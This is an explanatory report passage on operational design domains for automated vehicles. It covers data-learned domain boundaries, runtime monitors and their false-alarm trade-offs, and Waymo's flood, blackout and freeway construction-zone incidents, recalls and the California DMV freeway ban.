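The methods described so far need somebody to write the ODD first, which is hard when the limits depend on one another in complicated ways, as wind, speed and altitude do for an aircraft. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the boundary from records of past operation. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

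The method gives every recorded point i a score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) ÷ sᵢₖ)²)

Here x is the current condition, k runs over the parameters, and s sets how quickly the score falls in each direction. The method makes s larger where recorded points lie close together and smaller around an isolated point, which therefore vouches for little beyond itself. It then combines the scores of all N points:

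α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If only two points are near enough to matter, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the domain when its combined score reaches a threshold. If the data include conditions known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby curves until the score at each of those conditions is below a set maximum.

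To choose the threshold, the researchers set aside some records from inside the domain and decide what share of such conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they choose 10%, they set the threshold so that a new condition from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below it.

Researchers tried the method on two preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres, with 622,110 recorded points, and one for horizontal manoeuvres, with 385,925. The true domain was known in both cases, so they could check the learned boundary against it with a million test conditions.

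More than 99% of the conditions that the learned boundary accepted were inside the true domain. Accepting every condition would have given 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. However, the learned domain was much smaller than the true one. At the chosen threshold, the boundary accepted only 59% of the valid vertical conditions and 46% of the valid horizontal ones.

Those rejections far exceed the 10% budget because the budget applies only to conditions like those in the records. The test conditions were spread across the whole domain, including large parts that the recorded flights had never covered. A fleet expanding into a new town would have the same problem, with many harmless streets counting as outside until someone had driven them.

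The method improves on a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's domain, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The learned boundary wrongly accepted 4%, and about 0.5% when given examples from that region.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is that the boundary follows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If a fleet had often driven through thick fog and avoided accidents by luck, its learned domain would include thick fog. People also still choose the parameters, so a boundary learned from speed, light and rainfall would miss snow on the road, just as the campus shuttle's four written checks did.

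Learned rules can also be strange in less obvious ways. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start with an expert analysis of hazards for a self-parking car, then refine the limits with a decision tree, a method that learns a series of yes-or-no splits from simulated runs. In their published example, for one combination of light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h back inside if there is little rain. When there is little rain, a car doing 60 km/h satisfies both rules, but it makes no sense to allow 60 km/h where 50 km/h is too fast. An expert therefore needs to review any boundary suggested by simulated runs before a car uses it.

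### Inside the written domain but outside the training data

Even if a system reads every written attribute perfectly, it can miss conditions that were absent from the examples used to train part of it. The makers may have specified daylight and a dry road, and trained an image detector on thousands of daylight pictures. A low sun reflected in a shop window would be within the written limits even if none of those pictures included one.

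*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap for a system that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The written domain's requirements include a fully visible runway, clear daylight and an aircraft within a certain cone of positions and angles. Of the 12,212 available training images, 64% met the limits on position and angle, and the researchers trained only on those.

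They compared three monitors, which look for trouble in different places:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the written limits.
- The training-data monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejects values that were rare in training.
- The model monitor examines numbers from inside the detector and rejects patterns that differ from those of correct detections.

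The researchers ran them on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the detector had not seen. They counted a result as an error unless the detector placed the runway quite precisely. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
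| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The ODD monitor caught fewer than a quarter of the detector's errors. The other errors happened at positions and angles that the specification allows. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, because each found some that the others missed.

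The last column is more discouraging, because with all three monitors the system rejects about 41% of images, yet the error rate among those it accepts falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would leave the rate at 20.2%, so these monitors are only a little better than chance at picking out the images the system gets wrong. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and better ones should catch more errors. They acknowledge that the loss of availability is too great for use in safety-critical systems.

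A second experiment added blur, noise, fog and excessive brightness to the images but left the position data unchanged. The ODD monitor could not react to any of these changes. Missing the fog was a monitoring failure, because the written domain excludes fog but the monitor had no weather data. The written domain sets no limit on electronic noise from the camera, so the monitor had nothing to check it against.

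The training-data monitor reacted strongly to most of these changes. In the heaviest fog it caught nearly all the errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images, including most of those the detector handled correctly. With medium "frosted" blur it missed about 85% of the errors. Its four measurements describe how an image looks, not what it contains, so an image with an unfamiliar vehicle parked on the runway could pass all four.

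### Missed exits and false alarms

Almost every monitor has adjustable sensitivity. Raising it reduces missed exits, in which the vehicle carries on outside its domain, but increases false alarms, in which it stops or hands over control for no reason. Ünal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary stop in dense traffic is itself dangerous.

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips, and 100 of them run into fog too thick for the ODD. The operator can choose among three settings for the fog monitor.

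| Setting | Missed exits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Medium | 15 | 198 | 30% |
| Sensitive | 5 | 990 | 9% |

Moving from the relaxed to the medium setting prevents 25 missed exits and causes 178 more false alarms, or about 7 for each exit caught. Moving from medium to sensitive prevents another 10 missed exits and causes 792 more false alarms, or about 79 for each exit caught. The sensitive setting therefore makes sense only if driving on into thick fog is at least 79 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That may be true on a quiet road with a wide shoulder, but on a crowded motorway, where a stopped car may cause a crash, the operator might prefer the medium setting.

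A well-chosen ODD leaves few exits to detect, and when exits are rarer, making the monitor more sensitive adds more false alarms for each extra exit it catches. If only 10 trips in 10,000 met thick fog and the monitor were otherwise the same, moving from the medium to the sensitive setting would add about 800 false alarms for each extra exit caught.

Frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely during a trip. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and each check has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. Over a half-hour trip of 1,800 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 83%. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but if the car has entered fog, waiting two more seconds at 72 km/h means driving another 40 metres in it. Requiring several alarms also helps little if the cause is a dirty lens, which produces the same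 wrong reading every time.

### The lack of results from public roads

None of these experiments measures how often a monitor fails to detect that a system has left its domain during ordinary service on public roads. Ünal and colleagues used still photographs, Dario and colleagues used synthetic images, and Yu and colleagues and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance relied on simulation. Christensen and colleagues drew their test conditions from the same sources as the records they used to set their boundary, and have not tested what happens when operation differs from development. Sun's data from real operation come closest, but they cover one research project and a classifier built around a detailed map.

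A road trial would need an independent record of the true conditions, for example from roadside weather stations or human review of the video, because a monitor does not record the exits it misses. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits, an operator would have to record about 300 independent exits with no misses. For a rare condition such as black ice, that could take a fleet several winters.

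Companies that run robotaxis may have such records, but the reports California requires of them are better at revealing false alarms than missed detections. The count of immobilised vehicles includes cars that stop unnecessarily and block a lane, but if a car keeps driving outside its domain and nothing goes wrong, the company reports an ordinary trip.

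## Floods and a power cut: when conditions change across a city

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that it might not be able to cross. The car slowed but drove on, and the flood swept it into a creek, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. Nobody was hurt, but retrieving the car took most of a day, according to GovTech.

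This car identified the conditions well enough but then failed to respond properly, whereas most of the experimental monitors had trouble identifying conditions correctly.

### A recall that changed the domain

Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It defined the defect narrowly: on higher-speed roads, a car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane may slow down without stopping. Unlike one driver's misjudgment of a flood, a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it. Both generations of Waymo's driving system had this fault, so the recall covered all 3,791 vehicles that the company had equipped for driverless operation.

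Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" on the day of the flood, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo owns all the affected cars and applied the change to every one that same day.

This interim remedy changed the domain without changing the cars' driving skill. Suppose a 40 mph road dips beside a creek. Waymo could remove the road from its maps, or close it to the fleet whenever heavy rain is likely. If a car still reached the dip when it was flooded, it could slow down and drive into the water, as a Waymo car did in San Antonio. The remedy reduces how often cars encounter floods through an operating restriction, like those Waymo may change daily under its California permit.

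It can only do that if somebody knows in advance where and when flooding is likely. A burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, which would not trigger a weather control. AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer.

Waymo told NHTSA that it was developing a final remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since filed one. A Waymo spokesperson told FOX Weather (*Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*) that the company was working on "additional software safeguards", which could change how a car behaves once it has found water.

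### Forecasts, warnings and actual flooding

Waymo has used several different conditions to trigger its weather restrictions. According to the Miami Herald, the company says that its cars can handle heavy rain, but that it may pause service when rain is intense or flash flooding is possible. The accounts of pauses below draw on KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026), ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) and coverage of individual floods.

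| Pause | Area | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | A flash flood warning |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | A car in a creek |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Flooded streets and a stranded car |
| 21 May 2026 | Austin, Dallas and Houston | A forecast of severe storms |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flooded streets and stuck cars |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | A forecast of storms and very high tides |

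Three of the six pauses came only after cars were in trouble. San Antonio had two flash flood warnings on the day of the accident, but the public accounts do not show whether either took effect before the car drove into the water.

The timing in Atlanta is clearer, and it shows how little notice a warning can give. A nearly stationary storm formed over the west of the city at 4:49 pm on 20 May. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026), issued at 5:16 pm, reported that flash flooding was under way or would begin shortly. FOX 5 Atlanta's *This is why the Downtown Connector flooded during rush hour* (2026) reports that water had blocked a downtown highway since 5 pm, although its timeline shows that traffic cameras first recorded trapped cars at 5:32. Drivers on that highway therefore had about 15 minutes' warning at best, and perhaps none, and the water rose within two minutes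 once it came.

Waymo says its car encountered the flood before any flash flood alert went out. That is plausible given these times, but the company has not published exactly when the car entered the water. It also says that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring.

Rainfall alone would have been a poor guide to flooding that afternoon. Leaves and litter had collected in Atlanta's storm drains during weeks of dry weather and kept the water from draining. A rainfall threshold based on earlier storms could have permitted driving in rain that the drains would normally carry away.

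Waymo said it had to recover one car and that the flooding "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC, spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute in a Waymo that got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. It then drove at normal speed into water near Morehouse College and got out by itself after several minutes. The third time, it took the deeper right-hand lane under a bridge while other cars were getting through on the left.

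The church car park case is particularly awkward because the car drove into water while looking for somewhere safe to stop. The defect Waymo defined in its recall filing is limited to higher-speed roads, so it does not cover what happened there. People misjudged the flood too. Firefighters found four stranded vehicles on the highway, and one driver had climbed onto a car roof.

AJC (2026) later reported that service in Atlanta resumed after about a week. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service cannot avoid bad weather for ever, "because the world also needs to function in inclement weather".

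### The Bay Area storm of 18 November

By November, Waymo was tracking the approaching storm and reducing its Bay Area fleet before the rain arrived, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several of the remaining cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

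At about 10:20 am, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Elsewhere in the city, a passenger posted that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach customer support. Waymo paused the service at around 11 am.

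The car on Oak Street made nearly the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. It stayed out of the water, which was the aim of the recall, but the lane was passable and stopping there made the traffic worse. Making cars more cautious about water keeps some from driving into floods but causes others to stop at shallow puddles, much as a more sensitive fog monitor produces more false alarms.

Reducing the fleet means fewer cars can get stuck, but those still on the road are no less likely to, and a single stopped car can block a lane. Five days later, with more storms and the year's highest tides forecast, Waymo stopped its whole Bay Area service at 4 am, before the weather arrived. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the pause had no end date.

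### The San Francisco power cut

Eleven months earlier, many Waymos had stopped in the same city during a power outage. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the car also asks remote assistance staff to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

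In January, Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller chronology. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending staff far more requests for confirmation than usual. Staff took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or sending them back to depots.

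Some cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of an intersection while traffic swerved around them. One Mission District resident counted five Waymos at the intersection outside his apartment.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. The commission's definition covers stops in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. That percentage doesn't show how long the stops lasted, because it includes any car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away.

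*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it cannot always separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the power cut.

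### How one event can stop much of a fleet

Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic signals, and each car on its own could usually do so. The new problem was the number of cars that needed help at once. An ODD describes the surroundings of one vehicle, so a monitor that checked each car against it could find nothing wrong while the queue for remote assistance grew.

A calculation with invented figures shows how abruptly the queue can build up. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, who each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes a request every 50 minutes, or 16 a minute across the fleet, and the staff easily keep up.

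In a blackout, each car might make a request after every 5 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would make 160 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 200 cars are moving, since they make 200 ÷ 5 = 40 requests a minute. The other 600 stand still, and each request takes about 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

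Either doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would get 400 cars moving. The operator could also take cars off the road before the queue forms, so the timing of a pause is important.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, blamed the disruption on an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By Waymo's account, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The cars then had to get off the streets, and San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had stopped taking riders.

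Stopped robotaxis can also block each other, as in images Smith cites in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Staff may therefore need to free particular cars first, and a system that treats every car as independent may handle that badly. Smith also questions whether a pause in a live traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. He argues that Level 3 may describe a car better than Level 4 if it waits there for help when a human driver would not.

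The problems during the floods had the same basic cause. Heavy rain covers a whole district, so many cars meet water within the same hour and may all pull over, stop or need help at once. A single car that can't handle the conditions can reasonably stop on a quiet street, but dozens stopping on main roads during an emergency can block other traffic, fire engines and the crews coming to retrieve the cars.

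### Waymo's changes and its defence

Waymo told the commission that it had already made two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they make fewer requests. The alert is in effect a domain monitor for the fleet, since it detects a change that no single car can measure. The regional marking lets cars cross dark junctions more decisively, but it also means that humans check fewer of the cars' decisions in a blackout.

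The company wrote that the cars had recognised and crossed dark signals successfully in the vast majority of cases. It added that not all the long stops involved dark signals, and that some may have had other causes, such as congestion and erratic human drivers. It did not think the event raised any safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. At a city hearing, it apologised for the disruption and acknowledged that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the first responder hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

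San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants the duration and location of each stop, which Waymo reports to the commission confidentially. The city notes that dispatchers had trouble getting an effective response from the hotline as early as June 2025, well before the blackout.

Officials are particularly worried about an earthquake, which could damage roads, start fires and cut power at the same time. Smith points out that if wireless networks failed as well, remote staff could not contact the cars. Faster replies and extra staff would then not help, and any car that needed confirmation would have to get out of the way by itself.

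## Freeway construction zones and California's ban on Waymo

Roadworks can change a short stretch of one road overnight, whereas floods and power cuts change conditions across much of a city. In 2026 several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, and on 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025.

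### The spring incidents and the first recall

The first incidents in the federal record happened in Phoenix. On 11 April, a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs and into a pre-planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more Waymos did the same on 19 April. Waymo reported these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the recall that followed. On 20 April, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures and how its cars responded to them.

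A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose car sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

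The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which used the fifth generation of Waymo's system and could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones better and gave these zones higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned construction earlier and to let remote assistance staff do more for a car that had driven into a construction zone.

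Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway "operations" on 25 June, while Sataua reports that freeway rides came back gradually from late July. Both dates are probably right, with the cars returning in June and paying passengers about a month later. In California in 2025, Waymo also ran cars on freeways for weeks before it sold rides there.

### The November ban and the second recall

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A video of the attempt spread widely.

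The DMV issued its order on 11 November. A spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the department had found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). He also cited the similar incidents of 18 May. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows the department that it has taken "effective corrective actions".

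Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere on the same day, although the DMV has authority only in California. The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

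On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the system, apparently the whole driverless fleet. (One early press report gave 3,871, which is the size of the June recall.) The chronology for 26E086 lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the chronology lists three more events on 9 November.

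The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

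The two freeway recalls together list 24 entries into closed roads or lanes.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes, presumably including the three cars near Burlingame |
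| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones |

The true total may be higher, because Waymo wrote that its committee had considered "these and other events" in May.

At least 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days, probably because signs or cones that mislead one car tend to mislead others running the same software. Staff who notice the first entry quickly can therefore prevent more by closing that stretch to the rest of the fleet. Similarly, the alert that Waymo added after the San Francisco blackout lets staff react to a surge in requests.

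It is hard to tell how much the June software helped, because the fleet had grown and Waymo has not published how many freeway miles it drove in either period or how many construction zones its cars passed correctly. The spring list has 13 incidents in 38 days, and the autumn list has 11 in 40. If the cars passed three times as many construction zones in the autumn, the error rate fell by more than two thirds. The autumn incidents were enough for the DMV to conclude that the corrective actions had failed to prevent them.

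### Failing to recognise works, or giving them too little weight

In its June filing, Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs for the closed ramps. The Bay Area incidents are harder to explain, since a car can detect a cone and still drive past it. Driving software commonly compares several possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest estimated penalty score, which combines collision risk with factors such as broken traffic rules and harsh braking. Waymo has not published the scores its cars calculated on 18 May, so the following figures are invented.

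Suppose a car's lane is about to merge beside a lorry. Squeezing in has a cost of 8. Slipping between the cones into the empty lane next to it has a cost of 2 if that lane is really open and 60 if crews are working there. If the software estimates the probability of works as p, the expected cost of driving between the cones is:

2 × (1 − p) + 60 × p = 2 + 58p

This is less than 8 whenever p is below about 10%. A car that detects the cones but assigns a low probability to roadwork will therefore drive between them, which is a failure of recognition.

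If the engineers had set the penalty for entering a construction zone at 7 instead of 60, the car would drive in even if it were certain that crews were there, because 7 is less than the penalty of 8 for staying out. A better cone detector would not correct this failure, which comes from the car's priorities. An observer beside the road could not distinguish it from a detection failure, so Waymo had to examine the cars' records to find the cause, and its remedy had to address both kinds of failure.

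A car could also make a second mistake after entering a construction zone, by failing to slow down. The filing describes cars driving "at speed" inside the works. A person who took a wrong turn into a construction site would normally slow down on seeing an excavator, even before working out what had gone wrong. The June update added a similar response. The software can slow the car on weak evidence of construction, so the response gives some protection when recognition is poor.

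Waymo wrote in the November filing, quoted by Wilkins, that the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. So recognition was still part of the problem after an update meant to improve it. Waymo told the press that the cars had entered the lanes because of "unusual circumstances".

The traffic break required a different kind of recognition, because the patrol cars were plainly visible but a driver had to understand that they were holding back all the traffic. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone, so it might not have applied to a roadblock on an open road.

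### Why "freeway" is too coarse a category

Waymo's approved ODD included every type of road and did not exclude freeway construction zones, so all 24 entries were inside the domain as far as road type was concerned. Freeways are in some ways the most orderly roads a robotaxi uses, because they normally have no pedestrians, crossings or oncoming traffic. Construction can remove several of these advantages overnight. People stand on the road, lorries enter slowly from unexpected places, and a lane that was open the day before may end at a trench.

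Shakeri proposes writing conditions in true-or-false form, and the condition "road type = freeway" stays true before, during and after construction. The digital map and the speed limit on it may also stay the same. But Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that lanes, cones and signs in construction zones can change quickly. A record of safe driving on Route 101 on ordinary days is therefore little evidence that a vehicle will drive safely there on the night of a closure.

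A finer condition, such as "lane closed by works = false", would help only if the monitor could recognise the works, which the cars failed to do. Entering a closed lane would then count as a domain exit, and the car would have to stop or leave. If the car misclassified the closed lane as open, however, the monitor would register all the conditions as satisfied.

The broad category's one advantage is that a car can check it easily, since it needs only its position and a map to know that it is on a freeway. The DMV's ban therefore removes the hazard on freeways without relying on the cars to see cones, but it also rules out every freeway mile where nobody is working.

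One compromise is to use information from outside the car. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, as they had in Phoenix, and an operator can turn a closure schedule into a geofence that applies only during the roadwork. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a region has 300 miles of freeway and crews are working tonight at ten sites, each taking up one mile including its approach. The schedule lists eight of them.

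| Rule for tonight | Miles available | Work sites the cars can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all freeways | 300 | 10 |
| Close the listed sites | 292 | 2 |
| Ban all freeways | 0 | 0 |

Closing the listed sites removes four fifths of the encounters and less than 3% of the miles. The cars must still recognise the other two sites by themselves, where the crew may have started early, moved the cones further than planned or come out to repair a broken barrier. Waymo's June remedy included better information about planned works and better recognition on the road. Cars still entered construction zones in the autumn with both measures in place, but the published accounts do not give the number of those works that were scheduled.

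### Three ways of enforcing the limit

Three bodies could keep Waymo's cars off freeways or make the company repair the cars: Waymo's safety committee, the federal regulator NHTSA through its recall process, and the California DMV through its permits. They had different information and acted at different speeds.

| | Waymo's safety committee | Federal recall process | California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
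| **Information** | The cars' own records | Waymo's filings and NHTSA's inquiries | Waymo's reports, answers to the DMV's questions and public evidence |
| **Response to 18 May** | Restriction the next day | Recall decided after 21 days | No freeway ban |
| **Response to 5 November** | Software update the next day, pause after 6 days | Recall filed after 14 days | Ban after 6 days |
| **Power** | Can restrict the whole fleet, and lift the restriction | Can require a remedy and reports on it | Can bar driverless cars until the company shows it has corrected the fault |
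| **Area** | Everywhere Waymo operates | United States | California |

The committee had the best information and could act fastest. It restricted freeway driving the day after the five Phoenix entries and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area. Waymo says it also voluntarily told state and federal regulators about the spring restriction, according to *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. But nobody outside Waymo can make the committee act, and the company loses fares when the committee restricts driving.

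In November, Waymo was slower to stop than it had been earlier, when it imposed restrictions within a day. After its cars entered closed lanes in Burlingame, it changed the software but kept cars on freeways, and three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Waymo paused nationwide two days later, on the day of the DMV's order, though it might have done so without the order.

A recall takes longer, partly because it begins with the manufacturer. In both June and November, Waymo itself decided that there was a safety defect, described it and proposed the remedy. For the Phoenix entries, 58 days passed between the first incident and the decision to recall. In an earlier case, in which Waymos had started moving again while school buses still had their red lights flashing, it took 71 days, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In both cases the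 company had already taken other measures, so the recall mainly put the fault and its repair on the public record.

Without these filings, the public would know much less about the number of entries and nothing official about their causes. NHTSA can also require a company to report on a remedy after announcing it, and to answer questions if the remedy fails. In November, almost a year after the recall, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, Claims Journal reports.

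The DMV had less information than Waymo and let the company handle the spring incidents. Once the DMV acted, it could make Waymo prove its case before the cars returned, which neither of the others did. In June, Waymo judged its own remedy sufficient and began to resume freeway driving before it had filed the amended report describing the finished software. Since November, Waymo has needed the DMV's agreement to resume in California, but not in Phoenix, Miami or Austin.

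### Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt

Waymo says the freeway entries caused no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* also reports none from the 13 entries in the spring. The company calls its November recalls "standard steps" in improving the technology. It also cites its low crash rate compared with human drivers, but that comparison covers only surface streets.

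The absence of collisions is good news, but 24 entries are too few to show that entering construction zones is safe. If one entry in nine led to a collision on average, and the entries were independent, the probability of 24 entries without a collision would still be (8/9)²⁴, or about 6%. The real risk may be far lower. But many of the cars entered the same construction zone on the same day, so the entries are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

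A collision in a construction zone could also be unusually serious. Workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed and, unlike the passengers, have not chosen to take part in the service. Waymo acknowledged in its filing that driving through a construction zone at high speed makes collisions more likely. Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

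The DMV has not published a numerical standard for Waymo to meet. Sataua reports that the company must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. By the arithmetic used for domain monitors, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 300 different work zones without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 1%. Sending 300 cars past the same cones would not be enough, because they would probably all make the same choice.

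The ban also affects how Waymo can collect this evidence. In California, the company may test on freeways only with a specialist in the driver's seat, who will normally take over before the car reaches the cones. Each takeover keeps the crew safe but prevents engineers from seeing whether the software would have turned away by itself, so they must work that out in simulation.

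## Tesla: a stated domain that the software did not enforce

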